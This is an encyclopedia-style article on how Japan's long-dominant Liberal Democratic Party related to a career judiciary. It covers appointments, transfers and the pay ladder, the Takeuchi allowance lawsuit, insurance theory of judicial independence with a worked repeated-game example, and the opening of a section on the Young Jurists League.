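# Dominant parties that keep courts weak: Japan's Liberal Democratic Party and judicial dependence

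## Japan's courts and the party that governed from 1955

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) is a conservative party that governed Japan continuously from 1955 to 1993. Japan held free and contested elections throughout those years. Its constitution, in force since 1947, makes judges independent and gives courts the power to strike down laws. Yet the courts rarely ruled against the party on questions that mattered to it, and scholars have argued since the 1990s about why. Much of the argument concerns how Japan hires, moves and promotes its judges. It also concerns the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer's 1994 claim that politicians who expect to keep winning elections have little reason to leave judges alone.

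Ramseyer and the economist Eric Rasmusen later reported, in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (2001), that judges who deferred to the ruling party in sensitive disputes went on to better posts than those who did not. By contrast, the legal scholar John O. Haley ranks Japanese judges among the world's most honest and politically independent in *The Japanese Judiciary*, an essay first presented in 2002.

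The two camps disagree less than they appear to. According to Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2005), in their draft law-review article *The Case for Managed Judges*, Haley accepts their description of how the courts work and that most politically sensitive cases were decided in the LDP's favor, but rejects the idea that LDP politicians brought this about.

### Two kinds of freedom

Judicial independence means judges' freedom to decide cases without reward or punishment from politicians. A judge who rules against the government and then misses a promotion because a minister objected lacks this independence. If the promotion fell through because senior colleagues disliked the ruling, the judge lacks freedom from senior judges, which is a separate matter.

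Haley argues that judicial independence in Japan has never meant that an individual judge is free of control from inside the judiciary. Career judges belong to a largely self-governing bureaucracy in which seniors and peers train and watch everyone, and Haley thinks a judge's personal autonomy "cannot exist" in such a body. The court system as a whole can therefore be free of politicians' control while each trial judge remains heavily exposed to control by superiors.

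The distinction is hard to apply because politicians may choose the senior judges, who could then be passing on the politicians' pressure or applying their own. A trial judge's transfer to an unwanted post after an unwelcome ruling would look the same in either case.

### The LDP's hold on office

Two conservative parties merged in November 1955 to form the LDP. It won more seats than any rival at every general election for the next four decades and supplied every prime minister until August 1993. Political scientists call a party like this dominant because it wins contested elections so regularly that it expects to stay in office.

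The LDP had good grounds for that expectation. Its main rival, the Japan Socialist Party, never came close to winning a majority on its own, and from the 1960s the opposition vote was split among Socialists, Democratic Socialists, Communists and Komeito, a party with roots in a Buddhist movement. Electoral districts gave rural voters, who leaned towards the LDP, more seats per head than city voters. The party also gave its supporters what they wanted. Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe its leaders as practical politicians who aimed to please voters and business, most of whom wanted steady economic growth. Such leaders had little use for judges who broke new ground, since they could pass a statute if they wanted a new legal rule. They wanted judges to run the law efficiently and not interfere.

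The LDP governed for thirty-eight unbroken years, though its margins were sometimes thin. It fell just short of a majority in the lower-house elections of 1976, 1979 and 1983, and made up the difference with independents or, after 1983, a small coalition partner. In 1989 it lost its majority in the upper house. Throughout, it kept control of the cabinet, which appoints judges. Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe an "electoral lock" that lasted until the party temporarily lost power in 1993.

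### What the constitution provides

Japan has one national court system with four tiers. Summary courts, the lowest tier, handle small claims and minor offences. District courts hold most serious trials, and family courts sit at the same level. High courts hear appeals, and the Supreme Court, with a chief justice and fourteen other justices, makes the final decision. Haley counted 438 summary courts, 50 district courts with 203 branches, and eight high courts. Japan has no provincial courts like the state courts of the United States, so a judge who falls out with the national judiciary cannot move to another court system.

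Article 76 of *The Constitution of Japan* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 1946, official English text) makes all judges "independent in the exercise of their conscience" and binds them only to the constitution and the laws. Article 78 protects their jobs. A judge loses office only through public impeachment or after a court finds the judge mentally or physically unfit, and no executive body may discipline judges. Impeachment is partly a political process, since under Article 64 members of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, make up the court that tries the judge. But it is public, so a governing party could hardly use it quietly against a judge whose rulings it disliked.

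Article 81 of Japan's constitution gives the Supreme Court judicial review, the power to hold a law or official act unconstitutional. On paper, Japanese courts can therefore check a governing majority in the same way as American courts. Article 77 also gives the Supreme Court control over the courts' discipline and administration. The drafters meant to keep ministries out of the running of the courts, and the article does so, but it also gives the top of the judiciary a great deal of power over the rest.

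Politicians can influence the Supreme Court through appointments. Under the *Courts Act* (1947, Japanese Law Translation), the cabinet designates the chief justice, whom the Emperor then formally appoints, and appoints the other fourteen justices directly. A justice must be at least forty and have deep insight and wide knowledge of the law, and at least ten of the fifteen must have long experience as judges, lawyers, prosecutors or law professors. These legal requirements are loose, but custom narrows the choice further. Repeta's *Reserved Seats on Japan's Supreme Court* describes a practice of allotting seats by profession, and by Haley's count five or six of the fifteen are former career judges. It is disputed whether the cabinet or the judiciary really chooses the justices.

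Justices retire at 70, though voters can in theory remove them earlier. Country Studies' *The Judicial System* explains that each justice faces a retention vote at the first general election after appointment and again every ten years, and that a majority against removes the justice. No justice has ever lost a retention vote, and most join the court in their sixties, so they retire before a second one. The vote has put no practical limit on the cabinet's choices and gives sitting justices little to fear.

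Under Article 80, the cabinet also appoints lower court judges, but only from a list that the Supreme Court draws up. These judges serve renewable ten-year terms, so they need the Supreme Court to list them again every decade, while Supreme Court justices are secure in their posts until 70.

A Japanese paper written for UNAFEI, a crime-prevention institute in Tokyo with ties to the United Nations, attributes the Japanese courts' freedom from political influence to the constitution's guarantee of judges' status and to the way the courts have traditionally maintained their integrity. The paper considers the second the real difference from courts abroad.

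### How a judge's career runs

Japan has a career judiciary, which hires judges soon after their legal training and promotes them through its own ranks. In the United States, most judges reach the bench in mid-career, after building a reputation in other work.

A future judge must first pass the national entrance examination for the Legal Training and Research Institute, a school under the Supreme Court that trains judges, prosecutors and private lawyers together. For many years only 1 to 3 percent of candidates passed, and according to Ramseyer and Rasmusen most of those who became judges had failed several times first. New judges therefore tended to start in their late twenties. Recruitment begins at the Institute, where career judges teach the classes and look for promising students. Graduates who want to become judges apply to the Supreme Court.

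The personnel bureau of the General Secretariat, the Supreme Court's administrative office, selects new judges and lists them for the cabinet to appoint. Career judges on temporary assignment hold the Secretariat's key posts. A recruit serves a first ten-year term as an assistant judge, who normally may not decide a case alone or preside over a panel. Later terms, as a full judge, also last ten years, and retirement is compulsory at 65.

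Judges' terms are routinely renewed. Haley followed the 71 judges who joined in 1970 and found 53 of them still on the bench twenty-six years later. Fourteen had left early for private practice, ten of them within their first twenty years. Haley knew of only two judges whom the judiciary had ever refused to reappoint up to that time, though a few others may have resigned because they expected a refusal. Senior judges in the General Secretariat, not the cabinet, made both decisions by leaving the judges' names off the reappointment list.

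One of the two refusals grew out of the political conflicts around 1970. The other involved a judge who had turned down an ordinary transfer for family reasons, which shows how much the transfer system matters to the people who run it. The Courts Act formally requires a judge's consent to a transfer, but a judge who withholds it still needs the Secretariat's goodwill for reappointment when the ten-year term ends.

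Judges are transferred about every three years. The official reasons are to train young judges, prevent corruption and keep provincial courts as good as city courts. A transfer can take a judge from one end of the country to the other, or between a trial court and an appeal court. Haley describes the pattern as a spiral, in which judges repeatedly return to the same levels of court, each time in a more senior position.

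Judges value some posts much more than others, and Tokyo most of all, because it has the national government, the best universities, most large companies and, for judges with children, the best preparatory schools. An early assignment to the Tokyo District Court usually means a judge is on the fast track, as does a period in the General Secretariat, where a judge may handle other judges' transfers or draft Supreme Court opinions. Teaching at the Institute and working in the Ministry of Justice also carry prestige. After about twenty-two years a judge can expect to become a division chief (*sōkatsu*), a senior post with personnel duties in a local court. Some later head a district court, and a few finish as president of a high court.

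Branch offices, the small local outposts of a court, are at the other end. In Haley's figures from the 1990s, 35 district court branches had no permanent judge and 77 had only one. Almost every judge serves in a branch at some time, so a single posting there is weak evidence of low standing, but a long run of them is stronger evidence. Until shortly before 2005, the Secretariat also sent the recruits it rated lowest straight to a branch office or a summary court, so a judge's standing was visible from the first day.

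Pay follows a ladder as well. A statute fixes the steps, and under Article 3 of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Compensation of Judges* (1948) the Supreme Court decides which step each judge stands on. Assistant judges have twelve steps, from 265,300 to 443,900 yen a month. Full judges have eight, and after the amendment of 2024 they look like this:

| Step for full judges | Monthly pay (yen) |
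|---|---|
| 8 | 526,000 |
| 7 | 584,000 |
| 6 | 644,000 |
| 5 | 716,000 |
| 4 | 829,000 |
| 3 | 979,000 |
| 2 | 1,049,000 |
| 1 | 1,191,000 |

The top step pays well over twice as much as the bottom one. The largest jump, 150,000 yen a month, is between steps 4 and 3. The statute sets the amounts but does not entitle a judge to move up at any particular speed.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen offer Keiichi Konagamitsu as an example of a moderately successful judge. Konagamitsu came from Fukuoka, in the south, and attended Kyoto University, which Japanese usually rank second only to the University of Tokyo. Born in 1936, Konagamitsu probably finished university in 1958 but entered the Institute only in 1963, which suggests five failed attempts at the examination. The first posting, in 1965 at about 29, was to the district court in Okayama, a respectable city but not part of the fast track in Tokyo.

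Three years later the Secretariat moved Konagamitsu to the Tokyo District Court. It sent Konagamitsu to provincial Niigata after another three years, and back to Tokyo three years after that. Four years later, at 42, Konagamitsu went home to Fukuoka and stayed there until retiring in 2001 at 65, except for a few years teaching at the Institute in Tokyo. Konagamitsu's last post, held for eighteen months, was chief judge of the Fukuoka District Court.

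Ramseyer and Rasmusen report nothing political in Konagamitsu's career, which makes it a useful example. The Secretariat chose every posting. Konagamitsu's ten-year terms would have run out in 1975, 1985 and 1995, and each new term depended on a list the Secretariat wrote. The LDP governed without interruption for the first twenty-eight of the career's thirty-six years. Even a judge without strong views about the LDP had reason to care what the personnel office thought.

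Still, the courts manage judges much as other large Japanese employers manage their staff. Haley points out that big companies, government ministries and the prosecution service all hire young people, rotate them every few years and leave their promotion to a central personnel office. Haley knew of only one other judiciary that combined these features, South Korea's, and thought the closest American equivalent was the armed forces. The courts could have adopted this system because large Japanese organisations are run that way, so its existence alone is poor evidence that the LDP wanted a hold over judges. Judicial independence depends on who runs the system and what they reward.

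### From the prime minister to the trial judge

Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that politicians stand at the top, at a distance. Their argument runs through four links:

1. The Diet chooses the prime minister, so a party with a secure majority there fills the post.
2. The prime minister's cabinet chooses the chief justice and the other justices of the Supreme Court.
3. The chief justice supervises the Secretary General, the career judge who heads the General Secretariat.
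4. The judges on the Secretariat's staff decide where every other judge goes next and how quickly each one climbs the pay ladder.

If the prime minister appoints a chief justice who shares the party's preferences, those preferences can influence the lower courts through ordinary personnel decisions, without any minister having to contact a trial judge. An American chief justice, by contrast, cannot decide where lower-court judges sit or what they earn.

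Most career judges who reach Japan's Supreme Court have worked in its administrative office, the Secretariat. Two chief justices of the later 1970s came from outside the judiciary, one from private practice and one from the prosecution service, but every one who took office between 1979 and 2003 had been a career judge. All five whom cabinets appointed from 1983 on had worked in the Secretariat, and three had run it. Of the twenty justices who came up from the lower courts after 1983, sixteen had worked there. A chief justice who once ran the personnel office is well placed to carry out a government's wishes. But a cabinet that keeps appointing men from the same small office may just be accepting the judiciary's own candidates.

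The law also spreads power more widely than the four links suggest. Under the Courts Act, a conference of all fifteen justices, chaired by the chief justice, is responsible for administration. Ramseyer and Rasmusen treat the chief justice as effectively in command. That may well be right in practice, but it is a judgement about how the justices behave in the conference and can't be confirmed from the statute.

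They concede that the prime minister's influence took effect slowly. A government could appoint justices but not dismiss them, and the Secretariat could hold back a judge's promotion but not punish the judge immediately. The pace depended on how often seats fell vacant. Cabinets made 82 appointments to the Supreme Court between 1973 and 2003, a rate that would fill its fifteen seats about every five and a half years. Junichiro Koizumi, who became prime minister in 2001, appointed eight justices, a majority of the court, within two years.

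The LDP could wait five years for a friendlier court because, unlike a government that expects to lose the next election, it could replace the whole bench several times while in office. A dominant party therefore does not need a faster way to change the courts, which is one reason the absence of dismissals and scandals in Japan cannot by itself show that the party left judges free.

The chain can also work without punishment. Ramseyer (2019), in *The Japanese Judiciary*, a later survey with the same title as Haley's essay, calls the courts largely honest and meritocratic, and finds that the administrative office mostly uses its power to reward good work. The office can also penalise opposition politics but seldom sees a need to, because young lawyers who would chafe under the system can choose private practice instead. If that is right, a count of punished judges will understate the system's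 effect, since some of those it would have punished never joined. The effect is also harder to attribute to the LDP, because people may avoid a strict employer for many reasons.

### Pay, promotion and the Takeuchi lawsuit

Articles 79 and 80 of the constitution protect judges from one obvious form of pressure by barring any reduction in their pay during a term of office. In 2002, when the government was about to cut civil servants' salaries to match falling private-sector wages, officials had to ask whether judges' pay could fall too. *裁判官の報酬の減額について* ("On the reduction of judges' pay", posted online in 2024), a legal memorandum from that debate, concludes that it could. It argues that the ban is meant to stop anyone from pressuring a judge by cutting that judge's pay, and that a law lowering all judges' pay by a similar amount, in step with other public servants, does not create that risk.

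That reasoning bars the Secretariat from moving a judge down the pay ladder but, by implication, allows it to keep the judge on the same step. At 2024 rates, a judge who spends ten years on step 4 instead of step 3 forgoes a total of 18 million yen in monthly pay over that time, even though nobody has reduced the judge's pay. The same goes for postings. Article 78 stops the executive from disciplining a judge, but a move to a distant branch office does not legally count as discipline, and the executive does not order it.

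One judge has sued over the effect of transfers on pay. Hiroshi Takeuchi, a former private lawyer, joined the bench in 2003, served in Osaka and Nagoya, and then moved to the district court in Tsu, a smaller city in Mie Prefecture. His basic pay stayed the same, but he lost some of his regional allowance, a supplement that public servants receive in areas where private wages are high. According to CALL4, a website that raises money for public-interest lawsuits and supports this one, Takeuchi argues that the loss breaches Article 80, because the allowance differs so much between regions that a transfer can amount to a pay cut. The site describes it as unprecedented for a judge to be the plaintiff in such a case.

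The government defended the allowance in December 2024, in answers that the Ministry of Justice (2024) prepared for a lower-house committee. The ministry argued that basic pay is the same for judges nationwide and that the allowance only reflects local wages. It added that judges are public servants, so their allowances should stay in balance with other public servants' allowances. It saw no conflict between differences in total pay and the fact that judges do the same work everywhere. It also mentioned separate allowances that reduce the cost of long-distance moves and of living apart from one's family.

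Much may depend on the word "compensation" in Article 80's ban on cutting judges' pay. The pay statute distinguishes compensation from other salary, including allowances. If the constitution uses the word in the same way, Takeuchi has lost nothing that Article 80 covers. Takeuchi's side has a better argument from the purpose of the ban. The 2002 memorandum allowed a general pay cut because the cut singled nobody out, whereas a transfer affects one judge at a time and follows from a decision by the personnel office. On the other hand, the Secretariat does not set the rate for Tsu, and every public servant who works there gets the same one. The rate would be a crude way to punish a particular judge, though the judge would still receive less.

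The suit has also begun to draw out information about the pay ladder itself. CALL4's list of the state's tasks for a February 2026 hearing included providing figures on how many judges, across ten entry classes, had retired at or near the age limit while still on step 3 or step 4. Such figures would show how common it is for judges to stall on the ladder, but explaining why would require matching them with the judges' rulings.

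Ground News' *It's strange that a pay cut was taken after I was posted* (2025), a summary of an interview in the regional newspaper *Ise Shimbun*, reports that Takeuchi retired as a judge at the end of March 2025, aged 62, after four years as head of the civil division in Tsu. The case continued in the Nagoya District Court, with a seventh hearing scheduled for 14 September 2026. The judges hearing it receive the same kind of allowance, and the General Secretariat will decide their next postings.

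## Why a party might give up control of judges, and why a secure one might not

Elected politicians supervise the officials who carry out their policies. They promote some, pass over others and change the rules when a ministry is slow to act, and voters expect this of them. Judges also carry out policy, since they apply the laws that politicians pass, and a judge who blocks a law can do a government more harm than a slow tax inspector. Yet in many democracies politicians discipline bureaucrats and leave judges alone. Ramseyer and Rasmusen ask why politicians would treat the two groups differently, and why voters re-elect politicians who do nothing when judges obstruct policies those voters wanted.

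Public spirit alone does not explain why politicians would give up control of judges. In a 1996 draft on Japanese judges' careers, Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that an unselfish politician does not want judges to block a good policy any more than a selfish one does. Constitutional guarantees explain it only partly, because a determined majority can usually get round them. In their example, the US Congress could impeach a judge on invented charges, or rewrite the law on the courts to move the judge to an unpleasant post. Japan's constitution, which American officials helped to draft, protects judges in much the same terms as the American one. If politicians in the two countries treat judges differently, the reason is probably what they gain by holding back.

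### Ramseyer's two conditions

Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, argued that independent judges constrain a party while it governs but protect it when its rivals govern. A rational party therefore leaves judges alone only if it expects elections to continue and does not expect to keep winning them.

Both conditions are necessary to the argument. If a party expects elections to stop, it has no reason to think that later governments will show it the same restraint. A general who seizes power has no obligation to the old government, and a party that plans to abolish elections itself never expects to need protection. If elections continue but the party expects to win them all, independent courts would constrain it in every term, and it would never expect to need their protection.

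Epperly (2012), in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, describes a mutual bargain in which a governing party gives up some of what it could gain by pressuring judges so that its opponents will do the same when they govern. Epperly also stresses that contested elections are not enough to make judges independent. Japan had contested elections for four decades under the LDP, but according to Ramseyer its judges were still not independent, because the LDP saw little danger of losing.

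In 2003 the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg gave this idea its usual name, the insurance model, also called insurance theory. It holds that politicians accept independent courts to limit what rivals can do to them after they lose office. Their losses may be political, if the next government reverses everything its predecessor did, or personal, if it prosecutes former ministers on weak charges or takes their property.

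Epperly tested the long-held assumption that independent courts protect politicians who lose power, using records of what happened to national leaders who left office between 1960 and 2000. Leaders in countries with more independent courts were significantly more likely to escape punishment, even after Epperly allowed for democracy, economic development and the form of government. This does not prove that the courts protected them, since a country with a forgiving political culture may leave both its judges and its former leaders alone. But it makes the protection plausible enough for a politician to want it.

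### Promises and alarms

Apart from the risk of losing elections, a party might want independent judges because they make its promises more durable, as William Landes and Richard Posner suggested in 1975. Legislators offer laws to interest groups in return for money and votes, but a group will offer little for a law that the same legislators could repeal or reinterpret next year. It will offer more if judges enforce the original deal regardless of what current politicians want. Epperly compares the legislature to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The same reasoning applies to public debt, since lenders may charge a government less interest if a court can enforce its promise to repay.

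The argument depends on judges reading a statute as the politicians who passed it would have wanted, rather than as the current majority would like. Ramseyer and Rasmusen note that empirical studies have generally not found that judges do this. If they are right, independent courts add less to the value of a political promise than Landes and Posner supposed.

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave a reason based on supervising the bureaucracy. A government can supervise its officials through "police patrols", or regular inspections, which are expensive. Or it can rely on "fire alarms", which are complaints from people whom officials have mistreated. Lawsuits are a cheap fire alarm because citizens and companies find the problem and pay much of the cost. But lawsuits don't serve this purpose if officials can pressure the judge, so politicians have a reason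 to protect judges from officials. This only requires judges to be independent of the ministries, so a party could protect them from bureaucrats while keeping its own control over them.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen think the LDP did not need courts for either purpose. Its promises were believable without them because senior politicians from safe districts ran the party. These leaders expected to stay for a long time, and while they stayed they regularly received enormous sums, legal and illegal. Breaking a promise to a supporter would have put that income at risk. A farm group or a construction company could therefore trust them as a trader trusts a long-standing business partner.

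The LDP learned of problems with officials through its candidates' personal support groups, which grew out of an unusual voting system. For decades, each voter had a single vote in a district that elected several members. To win a majority in the Diet, a party had to win more than one seat in most districts, so it had to divide its supporters among several candidates. LDP candidates did this through their support groups, which handed out local spending and took up voters' complaints against officials. A shopkeeper with a complaint about a ministry could go to the local member's office instead of to court.

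Ramseyer and Rasmusen draw two further tentative inferences. People who sued the government over important matters may have come disproportionately from districts that did not elect LDP members, so the party would have had less interest in their complaints. Weak courts may also have helped LDP candidates, because a voter with no effective remedy in court had more reason to elect a member with influence over the bureaucracy.

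These substitutes for courts worked because the LDP was secure. Its leaders guarded their reputations because they expected to govern for years, and its members could help with complaints because their party controlled the ministries. The party's long hold on office therefore weakened the case for independent judges under all three theories, which makes it hard to say which one the Japanese case supports.

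The difficulty affects one of Ramseyer's original arguments. According to Epperly, Ramseyer reasoned that politicians in both Japan and the United States had to strike deals and supervise officials, so those needs could not explain why only the United States had independent courts. If the LDP could meet those needs without independent courts, the argument is weaker. American politicians may keep judges independent partly because they have no party organisation strong enough to meet the same needs.

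### A worked example

A small repeated game makes the bargain between parties precise. The numbers in it are an illustration, not estimates for Japan.

Two parties compete for office. In each period, such as a parliamentary term, one governs with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Compared with courts controlled by whoever governs, independent courts leave a party worse off by c in each period when it governs, because judges block some of what it wants. They leave it better off by b in each period when it is out of office, because judges block some of what its rival would do to it. Future gains count for less than present ones. A gain one period from now is worth d times the same gain today, a gain two periods from now is worth d² times as much, and so on.

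Suppose the party is in office and both sides understand that a single breach ends restraint for good. Leaving the judges alone costs it c now. In any later period, it will be out of office with probability 1 − p and gain b, or in office with probability p and lose c. Its average gain per period is therefore (1 − p)b − pc. Adding up all the later periods, each discounted, multiplies this by d + d² + d³ and so on, which comes to d/(1 − d). The party respects the courts only if the cost today is no greater than the value of what follows:

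c ≤ d/(1 − d) × [(1 − p)b − pc]

Let b be 3, c be 1 and d be 0.9, so that the multiplier is 9. The party's decision then depends on its chance of holding office:

| Chance of holding office (p) | Average gain per later period | Value today of all later periods | Worth paying 1 today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 18.0 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | No |
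| 0.95 | −0.8 | −7.2 | No |

The limit is a probability of about 0.72. The rival makes the same calculation with its own chance of winning, so both parties respect the courts only when p is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

When p is 0.95, the smaller party would gladly agree to independent courts, but it can rarely offer anything in return. The larger party loses an average of 0.8 per period by keeping the bargain. Patience does not make it more willing to do so, because a party that expects to win nineteen times in twenty also expects the bargain to leave it worse off in most future periods. With these values of b and c, no discount factor produces restraint once p reaches 0.75.

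Now suppose the parties are evenly matched, but elections have only a 50% chance of surviving from one period to the next, and restraint is worth nothing once they end. This halves d from 0.9 to 0.45 and cuts the multiplier from 9 to about 0.82. At p = 0.5 the average gain per period is still 1, so the value of the future is 0.82, which is less than what the governing party gives up today. No other value of p works for both parties. Ramseyer's two conditions therefore play separate roles in the game. The risk of losing makes protection worth having, and the survival of elections gives the parties enough time to repay each other.

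The game assumes the harshest possible penalty for breaking the bargain, a permanent end to restraint. A milder penalty would hold the parties to the bargain over a narrower range, so this assumption favors independent courts. Even where the bargain can hold, restraint is not guaranteed, because if each party expects the other to control the judges whenever it can, neither gains by being the first to hold back. The logic therefore gives better grounds for predicting that a secure party will keep courts weak than that evenly matched parties will set them free.

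Each side must also be able to see when the other has cheated. Ramseyer and Rasmusen's 1996 draft describes the ruling party's ideal as a judiciary that has a reputation for independence but does what the party wants. Such a judiciary would reassure investors and frighten bureaucrats without obstructing the government, so a party is always tempted to interfere in small ways. Routine transfers can hide this interference well, since an opposition party can't easily tell which of them are punishments.

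### Other formal models

In *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001) use their own repeated game to explain why American federal judges, Japanese judges in the 1920s and Japanese judges from 1950 to 1990 were treated differently. They call this an "alternating-parties" explanation. In the worked example, the American case would correspond to evenly matched parties, Japan in the 1920s to doubt about whether elections would continue, and Japan from 1950 to 1990 to a value of p close to 1.

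They also ask why politicians treat judges differently from other elite officials, which the worked example doesn't explain. The same bargain should apply to any official, such as a tax inspector or a police chief, whose neutrality causes the government a loss of c and gives the opposition protection worth b. One possible answer is that a government needs to direct these officials every day, so it would lose far more from their independence than from that of judges. With evenly matched parties and the other numbers unchanged, the parties stop exercising restraint once c exceeds about 2.45.

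Matthew Stephenson's *When the Devil Turns …* (2003) gives insurance theory a fuller formal model, in which independent judicial review lasts only if party competition is close enough, judges are moderate enough in their rulings, and the parties look ahead and dislike risk. The worked example reflects the need for moderate judges, since extreme rulings would raise c. It leaves out dislike of risk because it counts only average gains. A party that fears a large loss out of office more than it values an equal gain in office would accept independent courts at a somewhat higher p than 0.72.

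Competition may also lead to independent courts even when no party is insuring itself against defeat. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, by Boston, Carlson and colleagues, uses a game-theoretic model in which courts gain independence as competition makes the legislature less effective and leaves a gap for them to fill. Japan under the LDP fits this account as well as it fits Ramseyer's, because a party with a secure majority could legislate whenever it liked and left judges no such gap. The two accounts would predict different outcomes in a country where a party was sure of winning elections but too divided to pass laws.

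### What a party stands to lose

In *The Demand for Insurance*, Epperly and Zeng (2025) argue that a party's demand for the insurance independent judges provide depends on its chance of losing office multiplied by the harm it would then suffer. Similarly, people insure their houses against fire because a fire would ruin them, even though most houses never burn down. A government then weighs this demand against the disadvantages of having independent judges. Epperly and Zeng object that research on courts has mostly measured the chance of losing office and treated it as the whole demand.

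In the worked example, at p = 0.95, the larger party refuses to respect the courts when b is 3 but would respect them if b were above about 21. A party with a one-in-twenty chance of losing might therefore still want independent judges if defeat meant prison or exile for its leaders, but the harm would have to be about seven times as great as in the original case.

To measure the harm, Epperly and Zeng calculated the share of a country's earlier post-war leaders who had suffered imprisonment, exile or death after leaving office. In 1970 the share was over 60 percent in Venezuela, 12.5 percent in Costa Rica and zero in India. They combined this share with a measure of party competition to estimate the demand for independent courts. Across 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, courts were more independent where this demand was higher. In their preferred estimate, a rise from the lower to the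 upper quartile of demand goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in independence.

That estimate tries to account for the fact that weak courts make it easier to punish former leaders. Epperly and Zeng therefore predicted the demand for insurance from outside factors: oil production and foreign aid, which help governments stay in office, and the fate of former leaders in neighbouring countries. Oil money may well affect courts in other ways, for instance by paying for patronage, so the evidence for a causal effect is weaker than the evidence for a correlation. They also assume that every government loses the same amount by allowing independent courts, because nobody has found a good way to measure that loss.

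Ramseyer and Rasmusen attribute the dependence of Japan's judges almost entirely to the LDP's high chance of winning elections. They say much less about how defeat could harm the party's leaders, though leaders who took illegal payments presumably had reason to fear hostile prosecutors. If those leaders did have much to lose, their failure to protect the courts suggests that they either thought defeat very unlikely or did not expect judges to save them.

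Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue in *Managed Courts under Unstable Political Environments* (2007) that most lawsuits do not interest politicians at all. Governments of left and right both want careful drivers, fewer thieves, and courts that work quickly and predictably so that people can settle their disputes without a trial. A personnel office that rewards diligent judges helps courts work this way. A party that gave up its influence over that office might lose some of this efficiency as well as its political hold, which would add to c, the cost of independent courts.

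The LDP could override a ruling it disliked by passing a new statute, unless the court had held a law unconstitutional. The party would therefore have had most reason to care about a small group of constitutional cases and about disputes over election rules, and little reason to interfere in ordinary cases.

How much a government loses by allowing independent courts may also depend on how safe it feels. Popova (2012) argues in *Judges and Politicians* that political competition makes courts less independent in countries between settled democracy and settled dictatorship. A weak government needs favourable rulings more than a strong one, because a verdict against an opponent may keep that opponent out of office. In the worked example, c would rise as p fell, and a close contest could destroy the bargain it was supposed to support. Popova adds that most work on insurance theory concerns constitutional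 review and high courts. Routine lower-court verdicts do little to limit later governments, so a party worried about its future gains little from letting judges decide them freely.

Others who have studied undemocratic countries reach the opposite conclusion. Epperly's dissertation reports that competition is associated with more independent courts there too, and that its effect is larger than in democracies because losing power is more dangerous. Davis (2024), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, likewise argues that autocrats who see a greater risk of losing office are more willing to tolerate independent judges. The worked example is consistent with this. When elections had an even chance of survival, restraint failed at p = 0.5 with b at 3, but it succeeds if b rises to 3.5. High stakes can partly make up for doubt about whether elections will survive, so Ramseyer's condition about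 their survival looks more like a matter of degree than a strict requirement.

Popova limits the argument about weak governments to unsettled regimes, where any election may be the last, and Japan after 1955 was not one of them. The general point still applies to Japan's lower courts, because a theory about why parties accept constitutional review does not necessarily explain how they treat trial judges.

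### Motive and ability

A secure party has little motive to give up control of judges. It is also better able to control them, which is a separate cause of weak courts.

Supreme Court appointments are one example. American presidents choose fairly young justices because each appointment may have to outlast several changes of government, but justices who serve for twenty years sometimes change their minds. The LDP could choose people close to the retirement age of 70, whose opinions had little time to change. Of the 26 justices it appointed between 1983 and 1992, 23 were aged 63 to 68 and the other three were 60, 61 and 62 (Ramseyer 2009, *Predicting Court Outcomes Through Political Preferences*).

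Ramseyer and Rasmusen call the danger that the LDP avoided the "Harry Blackmun problem", after an American justice whose views moved away from those of the president who appointed him. Blackmun was over sixty when he was appointed, as Ramseyer admits, so appointing older justices avoids the problem only if they must retire soon afterwards. A party that feared losing the next election could not safely appoint justices so close to retirement, because its opponents might fill the vacant seats. For a party that stayed in power, frequent vacancies also provided more Supreme Court seats with which to reward senior judges.

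Lower-court judges respond to what they expect over a whole career. To explain how, Ramseyer imagines a research institute that belongs to a political party. The institute does not publish the work of employees who recommend a rival party's policies, and it promotes them slowly. Most employees learn to recommend what the party wants, and supporters of the rival party do not apply. The party hardly ever has to intervene, because everyone knows what it wants and that it could enforce it. Political scientists call this anticipated reaction.

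Such obedience depends on judges believing that their superior will still be in power later. A judge who starts at 29 and hopes for a good post at 50 has to guess who will influence the General Secretariat in twenty years. Under the LDP, it seemed obvious that the party still would, and judges had no reason to expect the standards for promotion to change. A government that might fall within two years can't credibly promise a young judge a good post decades later in return for obedience.

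In their 2007 article, Ramseyer and Rasmusen predict that when a long-dominant party loses office, the effect on the courts will depend on how long judges expect it to stay out of power, which may differ from what politicians expect. If judges expect the party back soon, the courts will change very little. If they expect the new government to last, some will begin to anticipate its wishes instead of the old party's. Others may refuse, and the new government may then start to interfere openly.

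The two explanations predict different things when a dominant party weakens. If politicians are motivated by insurance, a party that fears defeat should loosen its hold on the courts while it still governs. If ability matters more, judges should act more freely as they come to doubt the party's future, even if its leaders would like to keep control. Popova describes an example of the second pattern from the political scientist Gretchen Helmke's research on Argentina, where Supreme Court justices ruled against governments that were about to fall in order to distance themselves from the losing side before its successors arrived. Competition and bold judges can therefore be correlated even when no politician has loosened control as insurance.

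In their 1996 draft, Ramseyer and Rasmusen had not found even an anecdote of an LDP politician openly interfering in a judge's posting, and they considered three explanations. The party may have been unable to interfere quietly. Judges may have anticipated its wishes so well that it did not need to interfere. Or the party may have valued a reputation for leaving judges alone because that made its promises more believable. The explanations are easiest to tell apart where judges openly disagreed with the party, as many who joined the bench in the 1960s did.

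## The conflict over left-wing judges, 1969 to 1971

The Young Jurists League was an association of left-leaning lawyers, legal scholars and judges founded in the early 1950s. According to Haley, about 230 younger judges had joined it by 1971, roughly as many as the courts hired in two or three years. Its declared aim was to preserve the constitution. In practice this meant opposing the LDP, because the party wanted to delete Article 9, which bans armed forces, and the Socialists and Communists had blocked the change. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1999), in *Skewed Incentives*, note that many accounts describe the League as an affiliate of the Communist Party.

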